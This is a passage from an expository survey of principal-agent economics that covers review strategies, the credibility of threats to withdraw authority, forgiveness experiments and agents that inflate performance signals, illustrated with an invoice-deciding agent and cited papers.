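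The threat of withdrawal fails if the agent's last round is known in advance. Suppose the agent will retire on a set date, and until then the firm withdraws authority after any wrong decision. With δ = 0.95, the agent will be careless in its last seven rounds, because the rest of its career is worth too little to protect. If the firm took back authority seven rounds early, the agent would instead be careless in the seven rounds before that. Repeating the argument leaves no round in which the firm would want to delegate.

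Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, avoided this conclusion by using a looser definition of equilibrium. If neither side departs from an arrangement unless it would gain more than some small amount by doing so, cooperation can last through most of a long but finite relationship. Most later theory assumes instead that the relationship has no fixed end.

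### Radner's review strategies

In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985), the principal judges the agent on many rounds together. In each round, the principal announces what it will pay for a success and for a failure, the agent chooses how hard to work, and both see whether the work succeeded. Harder work makes success more likely but is more burdensome for the agent, who also dislikes risk. In a single round, an agent on a fixed wage would make no effort, so the principal has to pay more for success than for failure, which makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck. Both sides would be better off with a fixed wage and an agreed level of effort, if the agent kept to that level.

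A review strategy gives the agent a reason to keep to it:

1. For R rounds, the principal pays the fixed wage whatever the results.
2. It then counts the successes. The quota is the number it would expect from an agent that made the agreed effort throughout, minus a margin of error B.
3. If the agent has met the quota, a new review begins, and the old results no longer count.
4. If the agent has fallen short, the principal goes back to the inefficient one-round arrangement for M rounds and then begins a new review.

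The margin B protects a hard-working agent against bad luck, but it also allows a lazy one some slack. Radner sets B in proportion to R raised to a power between ½ and 1. If B grew only with the square root of R, as the standard deviation of the number of successes does, a hard-working agent would fail the same share of reviews however long they were. If B grew as fast as R, the agent could slack off in the same share of rounds however long the review.

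With a power of ¾, the margins for the invoice example might look like this:

| Length of review, R | Standard deviation of right decisions | Margin, B | Margin in standard deviations | Share of rounds in which the agent could be careless and still meet the quota on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 190 | 6.3 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 20 | 6% |

The values in the last column are large because a careless decision is usually still right. Each careless round lowers the agent's number of right decisions by only 0.1 on average, so a margin of 6 covers 60 careless rounds. Longer reviews reduce both the risk to a careful agent and the amount of carelessness an agent can get away with.

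The penalty also has to get longer as the review does. An agent that makes no effort during a review saves effort in all R rounds, so a penalty of fixed length would be too short to deter this once R was large enough. Radner therefore makes the length of the penalty, M, proportional to R.

Radner proves that this works without calculating the agent's best plan. If the agent made the agreed effort in every round, it would almost never fail a long review, so it would get nearly the full value of the efficient arrangement. Its best plan must be worth at least that much. A plan that often failed reviews would be worth less because of the penalties, so under its best plan the agent nearly always meets the quota. Since the margin is small compared with R, the principal also gets nearly everything it hoped for.

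The resulting theorem applies to any target, however close to full efficiency. For each target, there is a review length at which, if both sides are patient enough, the review strategies form an equilibrium, each side's average payoff is within the target distance of the efficient one, and the agent rarely fails a review. The patience required depends on the length of the review, so getting closer to efficiency requires both longer reviews and more patient parties. The principal must also keep its side of the bargain, as the next section discusses.

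The result extends to agents that know more than the principal about each round's circumstances, but Radner assumes that those circumstances are independent from one round to the next. The analysis does not carry over in general if the agent learns something at the start that affects payoffs throughout the relationship. The agent's type is information of this kind, so the theorem is about deterring agents and not about selecting them.

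### From worse terms to lost authority

During the penalty rounds in Radner's model, the agent still works for the principal, but on riskier terms and with less effort. Radner remarks that "noncooperative" might be a better name for this phase. A loss of authority can work as a penalty in the same way, provided that the firm would rather decide the invoices itself than leave them to a careless agent. The firm would then choose to work without the agent in any round in which it expected carelessness, just as the principal in Radner's model would choose the one-round arrangement. An agent that gets nothing while suspended also loses more per round than one that continues on worse terms, so the suspension can be shorter.

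Suppose the firm reviews the agent every 100 invoices, requires at least 84 correct decisions, and permanently withdraws authority if the agent falls short. An agent that is careful throughout has about a 2% chance of failing each review, compared with about 81% for one that is careless throughout.

At δ = 0.999, an agent that is careless for one whole review saves about 48 in discounted effort but raises its chance of failing by 79 percentage points. If it fails, it loses authority worth about 757 at the start of the review. The expected loss is therefore nearly 600, so the rule easily deters sustained carelessness. A careful agent keeps its authority for about 4,900 rounds on average. That authority is worth 836 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 500 when the firm acted on single wrong decisions.

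At δ = 0.95, the review comes too late to deter carelessness. At the start, the agent values everything after the review at only about 0.12, while being careless for 100 rounds saves it about 10. With this quota, an agent prefers being careful throughout to being careless throughout only if δ is at least 0.991.

Occasional carelessness is harder to deter. A single careless decision in the first round changes the result of the review only if it turns a right decision into a wrong one and the final count is exactly on the borderline. The chance of this is about 0.18%. At δ = 0.999, the agent's expected loss is still 1.4, more than the 0.5 it gains from being careless. At δ = 0.995, the expected loss is only 0.2, so the agent would be careless now and then, though not throughout.

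Longer review periods give the firm better evidence but make the threat more distant. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) estimate that the best length is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so halving the gap between δ and 1 roughly doubles the best length. Their earlier *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) covers a much wider range of rules and gives an upper limit on the strength of any player's incentives. That limit depends on how much the player discounts the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary during play.

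### Coasting and giving up

The figures for the 100-invoice review are for an agent that chooses its conduct at the start and sticks to it. An agent that can see its own results can do better by adjusting as it goes.

An agent with 81 right decisions after 90 rounds is exactly on schedule for a careful agent. It needs only three more from the last ten invoices to reach the quota of 84. If it is careless with all ten, it saves 5, and its chance of missing the quota is less than 1 in 10,000. Once it reaches 84, its remaining decisions can't affect the result of the review. Radner calls this coasting. Starting the next review as soon as the agent reaches the quota would remove only part of the problem, because an agent that needs just three of the last ten is already very unlikely to miss the quota, even if it is careless.

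Bad luck can also remove the agent's reason to take care. After its 17th wrong decision, the agent cannot reach the quota even if it gets every remaining invoice right. If this happens in round 60, the agent would decide invoices carelessly for the remaining 40 rounds.

Radner suggests that the principal could discourage coasting by giving the agent a share of the proceeds from successes beyond the quota. It could discourage giving up by making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short, so that every success still counts. Radner expects both changes to improve efficiency but does not know whether they would achieve the best possible result for a given level of patience.

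The second repair is easy to apply to authority. The firm could suspend the agent for a basic period plus some extra rounds for each missing decision. If withdrawal is permanent, it could more simply act on the 17th wrong decision at once instead of waiting for the end of the review. The first repair requires adjustable pay. A firm that can't adjust pay might count the surplus towards the next quota, but this would bring back the stored-up credit that CUSUM is designed to remove.

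### Releasing results in batches

Coasting depends on the agent knowing its results. If the firm withheld them until the end of each 100-invoice review, an agent with δ = 0.999 could not tell whether it was ahead or behind, and its best plan would be to take care in every round.

Withholding results also reduces the expected loss from mistaken withdrawals. Suppose the firm checks invoices in pairs and considers withdrawal only when both decisions in a pair were wrong. Both are wrong in 1% of pairs if the agent takes care with both and in 2% if it is careless with one, so one careless decision doubles the risk, just as it did when the firm judged each invoice separately. But a single threat now deters carelessness in two rounds, so the expected loss from mistaken withdrawal is 0.5 per pair instead of 0.5 per round.

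At δ = 0.999, the firm needs to withdraw authority after only about 7% of the pairs in which both decisions are wrong, and a careful agent's authority is worth 750. With groups of three, it needs to withdraw authority after about 60% of the groups in which all three decisions are wrong, and the value rises to 833. Groups of four don't work, because even certain withdrawal would be too weak a threat. A careful agent gets all four decisions wrong once in 10,000 groups, and one careless decision raises this only to twice in 10,000. A less patient agent reaches this limit with smaller groups. At δ = 0.95, even pairs fail, because the strength of the threat is at most 0.17.

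The agent must not learn the result of its first decision before it makes the second. If it knew that the first was right, it could be careless with the second at no risk.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that seem to bring consequences closer: a lower interest rate, which makes the players more patient; shorter periods during which the players cannot change their actions; and a shorter delay before they learn the results. If the players can see each other's actions, all three changes have the same effect. If they see only noisy results, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible when the interest rate is already low. Faster reporting gives the players more opportunities to exploit what they have just learned, and shorter periods leave less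 evidence for each decision.

Partnerships are an unfavourable case for deterrence. A bad result may not show which partner slacked off, so the only available punishment hurts both. Radner reports a related example, found with Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin, in which partners who discount the future at all remain a fixed distance from efficiency, however patient they are. A principal and an agent can do better because the principal knows whose work is being judged and can gain what the agent loses.

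Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that withholding results has little benefit when the parties are patient. They compare the best arrangement when everyone sees each result at once with the best arrangement when only a principal or mediator sees the results and can commit to a rule for using them. Judging many rounds together gives more precise evidence, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. Large punishments are harder to arrange as transfers from one party to the other and more likely to destroy value for both. For patient parties, this loss nearly cancels out the gain from more precise evidence.

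How much withholding results still helps depends on the actions available to the parties. If they have a finite number of actions, withholding results reduces the loss of efficiency by at most a factor proportional to the square root of ln(1/(1 − δ)). That square root grows very slowly, from 2.6 at δ = 0.999 to 3.7 at δ = 0.999999. In standard principal-agent problems with smoothly varying effort and pay, withholding results makes no difference, to a first approximation. Sugaya and Wolitzky add that their earlier work found large benefits in some games with less patient players.

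By this reasoning, judging results in batches matters most to a principal that can only withdraw authority and has nobody to replace the agent. A firm that cuts a clerk's pay for a few weeks after a mistake keeps the money, so it can respond to each result as it arrives without wasting anything. By contrast, when the FAA took back inspections from Boeing, Boeing lost the authority and the FAA had to find inspectors.

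### Choosing the date of a single review

A principal that can hold only one review before a deadline has to decide when to hold it. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for an agent whose pay can't go below zero or above a fixed cap. Output grows by an average of 1 per unit of time if the agent works and 0 if it shirks, but random noise obscures the difference. The agent chooses whether to work or shirk only twice, at the start and after the review. Nobody, including the agent, sees the output before the review or between the review and the deadline.

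With no cap on pay, the principal would have no use for a review. It could promise a very large bonus for a final output so high that only an agent that had worked could plausibly reach it. With a cap, the principal needs another kind of reward. To get the agent to work after the review, it has to offer expected pay that more than compensates the agent for its effort. If the agent can continue only by doing well before the review, this expected gain motivates it both before and after the review. Likewise, the chance to continue motivates a clerk who wants to keep deciding invoices.

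Although the score at the review can take any value, the best contract uses at most four outcomes:

- After a very low score, the principal dismisses the agent without pay.
- After a moderate score, the agent continues but has to meet a difficult final standard to be paid.
- After a better score, the agent continues with an easy final standard.
- After an exceptional score, the principal pays the agent the maximum at once and releases it from the remaining work.

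The principal uses dismissal and the difficult standard in all but one borderline case. It adds the two more generous outcomes only when the agent is hard to motivate before the review. Release with full pay is a reward in this model because the agent values only money and dislikes the work. It would not reward an agent that values authority for its own sake, like the one in the invoice example.

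A later review gives better evidence because the difference in expected output between working and shirking grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. But a later review also leaves less work to offer as a reward. In an example from Cetemen and colleagues, the project lasts 1.5 units of time and effort costs the agent 0.6 per unit. If the cap is 2, just above the lowest level at which the agent would work without a review, the best time for the review is 1.09, nearly three-quarters of the way through. The principal's expected payoff is then 0.239, compared with 0.195 without a review. If the cap is 5, no earlier review does better than waiting for the deadline.

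If the cap is slightly too low to make the agent work throughout without a review, a well-timed review can still make the agent do so. But the principal will sometimes have to dismiss the agent halfway even though the agent has worked.

Coasting reappears when the agent can vary its effort within each phase. An agent facing the easy standard would pass almost as often if it worked slightly less, so the principal has to make that standard harder. The four outcomes remain, but the easy standard becomes a weaker reward, and the principal relies more on release with full pay.

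Keeping the review date secret can help the principal. In a second example, with an effort cost of 0.72 and a cap of 2.6, the best fixed date is 0.86. The principal does about 5.5% better by drawing the date at random, with a 72% chance of a review at 0.095 and a 28% chance of one at 0.82. The early review would not motivate the agent by itself, but it leaves plenty of work to offer as a reward, and the possibility of the later, more accurate review provides the missing incentive. Even when the agent can vary its effort and infer the later date once the first has passed, Cetemen and colleagues find a random schedule that beats every fixed date, though by less than 1% in their example.

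In a model by Cetemen and colleagues, a review held very early and on a date known in advance does more harm than good. At 0.01 units of time, the expected outputs of a working and a shirking agent differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the principal would have to attach large consequences to a result that is almost pure chance. Many employers still begin with a short probation, which the researchers infer must serve purposes outside the model, such as finding out what type of worker the employer has hired.

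## Whether the principal will carry out the threat, and for how long

A threat of withdrawal deters an agent only if the agent expects the principal to carry it out. The calculations so far assume that the firm always does, but it may have good reasons not to.

A firm may not carry out its threat to replace a careless agent if doing so costs more than it gains. Suppose each wrong decision costs the firm 50, so that a careless agent costs it 5 more per round than a careful one. If the firm's discount factor is 0.99, replacing a permanently careless agent with a careful one is worth 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500. If recruiting and training a new agent costs 600, the firm does better to keep the careless one, and an agent that knows this has no reason to fear replacement. The firm could make the threat believable again by spending enough of the 600 beforehand, for instance on training a deputy, to bring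 the remaining cost below 500.

Withdrawing authority is even harder when the principal depends on the agent's knowledge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal that delegates puts less effort into informing itself. After a few years, a clerk may be the only person who knows which suppliers tend to bill twice.

A threat that works can also remove the firm's reason to carry it out. If the threat makes every agent take care, the firm knows that an agent that fails a review was unlucky. Even a very bad record can't change this belief, because it only multiplies the odds of carelessness, which start at zero. The firm would then like to forgive the agent, but an agent that expects forgiveness has no reason to take care.

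### How repeated play keeps the principal to its word

Radner solves this problem through each side's expectations of the other. During the penalty rounds that follow a failed review, the agent does whatever pays it best in the current round. The principal would gain nothing by going back to the fixed wage early, because the agent would take the money and make no effort. Likewise, a firm has no reason to lift a suspension early if it expects the agent to be careless until the scheduled end and would rather decide the invoices itself than leave them to a careless agent.

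The principal may also be tempted to break the rule during a review. An agent that has nearly reached its quota can reduce its effort, and the principal would like to stop paying the fixed wage as soon as this happens. In Radner's equilibrium, the agent stops cooperating after any such breach, both for the rest of the review and for a set number of rounds afterwards. This retaliation has to last longer than the principal's own penalty phase, because a principal that expects the agent to fail will soon face one anyway.

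For example, suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal and the fixed wage is 0.3. The principal earns 0.4 per round when both sides cooperate and 0.2 when they don't. Under Radner's condition, a very patient principal will keep its word in a 100-round review if the agent's retaliation lasts about 250 rounds longer than the ordinary penalty. Neither side needs a binding contract. The agent can see at once whether the principal has paid the agreed wage, so it needs no statistical test to detect a breach.

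Real doubt about the agent's ability makes the threat easier to believe. Suppose one agent in ten can never do better than 80%, while the rest are capable and take care. An incapable agent is about 85 times as likely as a careful, capable one to get 80 of 100 invoices right, so this record raises the chance that the agent is incapable from 10% to about 90%. The firm now wants to replace the agent because it probably can't do better, whether or not removing it deters anyone. A capable agent therefore has good reason to avoid a record that makes it look incapable.

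### Withdrawal without cause

A principal can also break its word by withdrawing authority from an agent that has done nothing wrong. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argue that a boss cannot formally give away a decision right inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decisions. Delegation is then only a promise, which the boss keeps as long as it is in the boss's interest.

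In one model, a boss promises to approve a subordinate's projects because the subordinate searches harder for them when approval is reliable. A boss who knows what each project is worth will sometimes want to veto one that suits the subordinate but harms the firm. Suppose a subordinate who trusts the promise is worth 2 more per round to the boss than one who doesn't, and that trust never returns once the promise is broken. If the boss's discount factor is 0.9, a boss who breaks the promise loses future benefits worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9), or 18. The boss will therefore accept a project that loses less than 18 and veto anything worse. A boss who can't tell good proposals from bad ones in advance faces a different temptation, so whether the promise holds may depend on what the boss knows. To make the delegation irrevocable, the firm has to give up ownership, for example by selling the unit.

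A principal that sometimes withdraws authority without cause weakens its threat to withdraw it for cause. At δ = 0.95, for example, withdrawing authority after any wrong decision deters carelessness. But if the firm also withdraws authority for no reason after 5% of rounds, the strength of the threat falls from 0.66 to 0.48, which is less than the agent gains by being careless. The agent then stops taking care because it has less to lose. Even a principal that may legally withdraw authority "for any reason", as the FAA may, risks this loss of effort, both from the agent concerned and from others who are watching.

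### Punishment that also hurts the principal

Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012), in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, study governments that rely on a local authority to prevent riots, terrorism or tax evasion. The government sees how large each disturbance is but not how hard the authority tried to prevent it. It can intervene and do the job itself, which works worse than relying on a diligent authority but better than relying on a negligent one. It also chooses how much force to use. Force beyond the minimum harms both sides and does not directly prevent disturbances, so its only use is as a punishment.

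A government that could bind itself would make every intervention permanent. Instead of intervening for a few periods after any fairly large disturbance, it could intervene forever, but only after the very largest ones, which are the strongest evidence of negligence. This would give the authority more reason to make an effort, for the same expected loss from intervening.

If the government cannot commit in advance, nobody would believe a threat of permanent, forceful intervention, because the government would soon reduce its force to the minimum to save money. It will keep up costly force only if it expects the authority to cooperate again afterwards, so forceful interventions are temporary. They also recur, because large disturbances sometimes occur even when the authority is diligent. If the government fails to punish one, the authority stops making an effort, and the government has to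 take over the job permanently.

The government must also choose between harsher and longer interventions. Suppose one more unit of force harms the government by 1 and the authority by 2, while one more period of intervention harms the government by 6 and the authority by 9. Added force then does the authority 2 units of harm for each unit the government suffers, while added time does only 1.5. The government should therefore use more force and end the intervention sooner, until the two ratios are equal.

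If effort becomes more burdensome for the authority, the government's interventions become harsher, shorter and more frequent. If force becomes less burdensome for the government, its interventions become harsher but less frequent, because a stronger threat lets it overlook more disturbances. Interventions become very rare when both sides are very patient.

Padró i Miquel and Yared compare the model with early imperial Rome, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. They leave out many details of each case, so the comparison shows only that governments have behaved roughly like the principal in the model, not that they did so for the same reasons.

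Interventions have to be temporary only because they are worse for the government than taking over the work. The government can always credibly threaten a permanent takeover with minimum force, because that is its best choice whenever it expects negligence. Similarly, a firm that would rather handle invoices itself than have an agent handle them carelessly can credibly threaten to withdraw the agent's authority permanently, but not to close its whole purchasing department permanently.

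The model assumes the two sides never renegotiate. After a large disturbance, both would gain by agreeing to skip the intervention and start over. If they always did so, the threat would deter nothing, and Padró i Miquel and Yared note that only permanent direct control would remain. A principal with many agents has more reason to refuse such a deal, because the other agents would expect the same leniency.

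### Permanent, temporary and partial withdrawal

An agent suspended for T rounds loses a share 1 − δᵀ of the value of its authority. At δ = 0.95, it loses 95% over 60 rounds, so a longer suspension adds almost nothing to the threat. At δ = 0.999, it loses only 6% over the same period. The table uses δ = 0.999 to compare penalties for failing the 100-invoice review, which a careful agent fails about 2% of the time.

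| Penalty for a failed review | Value of authority to a careful agent | Does it deter carelessness throughout a review? | Does it deter a single careless decision at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for 75 rounds | 986 | Yes | No |
| Suspension for 400 rounds | 939 | Yes | Just |
| Permanent withdrawal | 836 | Yes | Yes |

Permanent withdrawal therefore deters more than the firm needs, and the excess harms careful agents. With the 400-round suspension, a careful agent spends about 8% of its time suspended but always comes back. Whether suspension is also better for the firm depends on how soon it can get a good replacement. If one is available at once, permanent withdrawal requires only a single round of recruitment, while a suspension requires the firm to find cover for 400 rounds.

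Suspension is less useful against an agent that cannot improve, because the agent will be no more capable when it returns. An agent that is right 80% of the time would fail most of its reviews and spend about three-quarters of its time suspended. The suspensions would limit the damage, but the firm would be better off replacing the agent.

The firm can also narrow the agent's authority, for example by leaving it only the smaller invoices. Permanently removing a third of the agent's work would cost the agent about as much as the 400-round suspension. Narrowing also lets the firm keep learning from the agent's record. A suspension interrupts that record, and a permanent withdrawal ends it, so the firm never finds out whether the withdrawal was a mistake. But good work on small invoices is evidence about large ones only if both require the same skills and involve the same temptations.

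### Stepping in or replacing the agent

Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider a government that can replace the local authority at a cost. The government punishes only by replacing the authority if that cost is below a certain level, and only by intervening if it is above that level.

In the previous model, every authority is equally able. Foarta and Sugaya (2019), in *Wait-and-See or Step in?*, add uncertainty about ability. A principal, such as the World Bank, funds a series of projects run by an agent, such as a local mayor. The agent is either capable or inept, and a capable agent chooses how hard to work. Partway through each project, the principal sees a good or a bad signal. It can then stop the project and take a moderate loss, or let it run and risk a larger one. Between projects, it can replace the agent with another from the same pool without any loss.

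Stopping a project prevents a possible loss, but it also keeps the principal from learning whether the project would have succeeded. For example, suppose the principal loses 1 by stopping a project and 2 if the project fails. After a bad signal, a capable agent who has worked hard still succeeds 70% of the time, and an inept one never does. If the principal is then 60% sure that the agent is capable, letting the project run leads to an average loss of 1.16, which is 0.16 more than the loss from stopping it. Stopping the project leaves the principal's confidence at 60%. Letting it run gives a 42% chance of a success, which would prove that the agent is capable. A failure would reduce the principal's confidence to 31%, which might be low enough to justify replacing the agent.

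When the principal is uncertain only about the agent's ability, it should let some projects continue that it would stop if it cared only about the current project. It should stop a project after a bad signal only if its confidence in the agent is below a certain level, and it should replace the agent once that confidence is no higher than it would have in a newcomer.

This simple rule no longer holds when effort is uncertain as well. Foarta and Sugaya find that the principal should step in when its confidence is low or very high, but not in at least one range between the two. At low confidence, the agent is probably unable to rescue the project. At very high confidence, the principal has little left to learn and has already promised the agent so much future authority that the agent has little reason to work. Foarta and Sugaya note that nobody has tested this pattern among politicians.

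### An experiment on forgiveness

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond to bad conduct that may be an accident. They had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The game continued after each round with a probability of 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average.

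In the main sessions, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's. Further sessions, all with a benefit of 8, used error rates of 1/16 and zero.

At the lowest benefit, where game theory predicts no cooperation, players cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher benefits, they did so in 49% to 61%. Fudenberg and colleagues call a player lenient who keeps cooperating after the partner's first defection, and forgiving who returns to cooperation after punishing the partner. With a benefit of 8, both were more common when there were errors:

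| Error rate | Lenient responses | Forgiving responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people used in their last four games and simulated how well each strategy would do against that mix. The results below are for a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Share of players | Expected payoff per game |
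|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 4% | 24.0 |
| Stop for good after two rounds in a row with a defection | 5% | 27.9 |
| Stop for good after three such rounds | 11% | 29.2 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 7% | 29.0 |
| Defect only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds | 20% | 29.7 |

Leniency affected earnings more than forgiveness did. Players who never forgave but waited for three bad rounds earned almost as much as the most successful group, while those who stopped cooperating after one defection earned 19% less. The games may have been too short for forgiveness to raise earnings much. Players could also exploit leniency. A player who defected in the first round and then followed the last strategy in the table would have earned slightly more than anyone else, though hardly anybody tried this. At the lowest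 benefit, defecting every time earned the most.

Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016. This is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

The case for leniency is even stronger for the invoice firm. With an error rate of 1/8, a defection is seven times as likely from a partner who meant to defect as from one who meant to cooperate. A wrong invoice is only twice as likely from a careless agent as from a careful one, so a single wrong invoice is much weaker evidence.

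Punishment works differently when the parties are unequal. In the experiment, a player who punished by defecting saved 2 units in that round, whereas a principal usually loses something by withdrawing authority. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether principals carry out threats that would hurt them too. A player punished for an accident could also hit back in the next round, so pairs who copied each other's last move could keep retaliating. An agent that has lost its authority can't retaliate in this way. The players also couldn't replace each other, whereas the ability to replace an agent is one of a principal's main reasons for being strict.

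### Restoring authority without a new record

In a repeated game, a forgiving partner can watch for a return to cooperation because a player who has defected chooses again in the next round. A principal who has withdrawn all of an agent's authority can't watch for improvement in this way, because the agent makes no further decisions, however willing it is to improve.

If the principal withdrew authority as a sanction, it needs no new evidence to restore it once the agent has served the penalty, because the principal's rule included a promise to do so. Radner's principal likewise starts a new review without counting the old results. If the principal withdrew authority because it doubted the agent's ability, the passage of time is not enough to justify restoring it, since time alone provides no evidence about a lasting trait.

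New information about old decisions can be enough to change the firm's view of an agent. The firm considers the agent with 80 right decisions out of 100 to be 90% likely to be incapable. If three payments it had counted as mistakes turn out to be correct, that chance falls to about 45%. The firm may also learn that a faulty supplier list caused many of the errors, or it may have corrected their cause through training. Training changes what the firm can expect from the agent, although the old record still stands.

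The firm could also ask the agent for recommendations while a manager makes the decisions. A careful agent would need about 120 recommendations, on average, to cancel out the evidence from its 80 right decisions. But success in this trial would show only that the agent can do the work. An agent that wants its authority back has a strong reason to be careful during the trial, and may become careless once it has that authority again.

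In Foarta and Sugaya's model, the principal keeps an agent if it is more likely than a newcomer to be capable. If newcomers turn out to be worse than the principal expected, the principal may be right to bring back the old agent even without evidence that the agent has improved.

The principal can also restore a little authority to get the evidence it lacks. The alternate-week arrangement with Boeing gave the FAA new findings to compare with those of its own inspectors, after Boeing had gone six years without authority over the 737 MAX.

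## How agents adapt to a withdrawal rule

An agent whose future depends on its record has reason to manage the record as well as do the job. Coasting within a review is a mild example. An agent may also inflate its results, hide bad ones, gamble, avoid tasks that might expose it, or behave perfectly until the gain from deviating is large enough. Most of these responses weaken the link between an agent's record and its type, so the principal learns less from a good record than a calculation that assumes a passive agent would suggest.

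### Boosting performance near the cutoff

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2022) analyses an agent that can secretly improve its measured performance at a cost. The main application is a venture capital firm that funds a startup. The startup knows whether its business is viable, but the investor must judge from performance reports such as user numbers. A startup without a viable business can inflate those numbers, for instance with special promotions.

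The model has three parts:

- A good agent's performance grows at an average rate μ. A bad agent's average rate is 0, but it can boost this to anything up to μ. Random noise of size σ obscures the rate in both cases.
- A bad agent earns u per unit of time if it boosts fully and u + c if it doesn't boost at all, so c is the cost of full boosting. It earns nothing once the principal ends the relationship.
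- The principal gets chances to end the relationship at random times, on average λ of them per unit of time. It gains by dismissing a bad agent and loses by dismissing a good one. Performance has no value to the principal except as evidence of the agent's type.

Ekmekci and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides' behaviour depends smoothly and only on the principal's current belief. The principal dismisses the agent at the first opportunity once the probability that it is bad exceeds a cutoff. A very impatient bad agent never boosts, while a more patient one boosts only when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad. Boosting isn't worthwhile when its reputation is very good, because it is safe for the time being, or when its reputation is very bad, because it has too little hope of recovery.

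An agent boosts its performance most when the principal's belief about it is exactly at the cutoff, because a small change in belief can then decide whether the agent stays. The gain from boosting depends on how much performance changes that belief and how much the agent's prospects depend on it. But the more boosting the principal expects, the less it credits the agent for good performance, so each boost achieves less. The agent therefore increases its boosting until a little more would no longer be worth it.

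Let a be the intensity of boosting, from 0 to 1. Whenever the agent boosts, 1 − a is inversely proportional to the value of a small improvement in its reputation. If the agent boosts at 20% of full intensity at one belief, it boosts at 60% at another belief where the same improvement is worth twice as much. It never boosts fully, because a principal that expected full boosting would ignore performance, and the agent would then have no reason to boost.

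In an example from Ekmekci and colleagues, u and c are both 1, and the principal has two chances per unit of time to end the relationship. It gains 1 by dismissing a bad agent and loses 1 by dismissing a good one. Both sides value the next unit of time at about 61% of the present one, and the signal-to-noise ratio μ/σ is 1.5. Solving the model with these values gives the following figures, where expected performance is averaged over both types of agent.

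| Probability that the agent is bad | Intensity of a bad agent's boosting | Expected performance, compared with a good agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 35% | 31% | 76% |
| 50% | 64% | 82% |
| 56.5% (the cutoff) | 83% | 91% |
| 64% | 0% | 36% |

Expected performance improves as the principal's suspicion grows from 35% to 56.5%, and it peaks just as the principal becomes ready to dismiss the agent. The principal expects strong performance from both types at this stage, so strong performance does little to reassure it, and a result somewhat below expectations is enough to push its suspicion over the cutoff. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that expected performance always rises before the cutoff if the agent is patient enough to boost and the principal gets chances to act often enough.

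They compare the pattern with Theranos, WeWork and Luckin Coffee. Luckin reported selling 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its share price fell by 75% in April 2020, after it was suspected of fabricating sales data and then admitted doing so. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the three companies are famous for failing. The investors may also have believed the inflated figures, whereas the principal in the model correctly anticipates how much a bad agent will boost.

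### When precise signals and quick decisions backfire

For a given amount of boosting, a principal learns faster from a more precise measure of performance. But a more precise measure also gives a bad agent more reason to boost, because the agent is easier to recognise if it doesn't.

How soon the principal can act determines which effect is stronger. Suppose the measure is so precise that the principal recognises a bad agent almost at once unless it boosts. In the example, an agent that boosts fully forever has a steady income of 1. An agent that lets the principal recognise it earns 2, but only until the principal's next chance to end the relationship. If the principal has two chances per unit of time, those earnings are worth no more than a steady income of 0.4, so the agent prefers to boost. If the principal has one chance every ten units of time, they are worth 1.67, so the agent prefers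 to be recognised.

The dividing line is r × c/u chances per unit of time, where r is the agent's discount rate. In the example, the line is at 0.5. If the principal's chances are rarer than this, its payoff approaches what it would get if it knew the agent's type, as the measure becomes more precise. If they are more frequent, its payoff approaches what it would get with no information. In the second case, the principal still learns something, but never enough to change its decision. If it initially favoured keeping the agent, its suspicion can rise or fall but never crosses the level at which it would dismiss the agent, and it learns more slowly as its suspicion nears that level. If it initially favoured dismissal, it either becomes certain that the agent is bad or ends up almost indifferent.

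A measure that is pure noise also gives the principal no information. The principal's payoff is higher at intermediate levels of precision, so when the principal can act quickly, increasing precision beyond some point makes the principal worse off.

For the same reason, slower decisions can help the principal. Suppose the measure is extremely precise and the principal thinks the agent is equally likely to be good or bad. With two chances to dismiss the agent per unit of time, the right to dismiss is worth almost nothing to the principal. With one chance every ten units, it is worth 0.083, and with slightly less than one chance every two units, it is worth almost 0.25. The delay works like a promise not to dismiss the agent too soon, which makes boosting less attractive. But if the principal is 90% sure that the agent is bad, the right is worth 0.64 with two chances per unit of time and only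 0.45 with slightly less than one every two units. In this example, slowing down to that rate helps only if the principal is less than about 73% sure that the agent is bad.

If the principal and the agent both become extremely patient, at comparable rates, the principal again learns nothing useful from the record. The principal is willing to wait longer for evidence, but the agent is also more willing to make sacrifices to keep its position, and the second effect is stronger. If only the principal became more patient, it would eventually get nearly the full value of knowing the agent's type.

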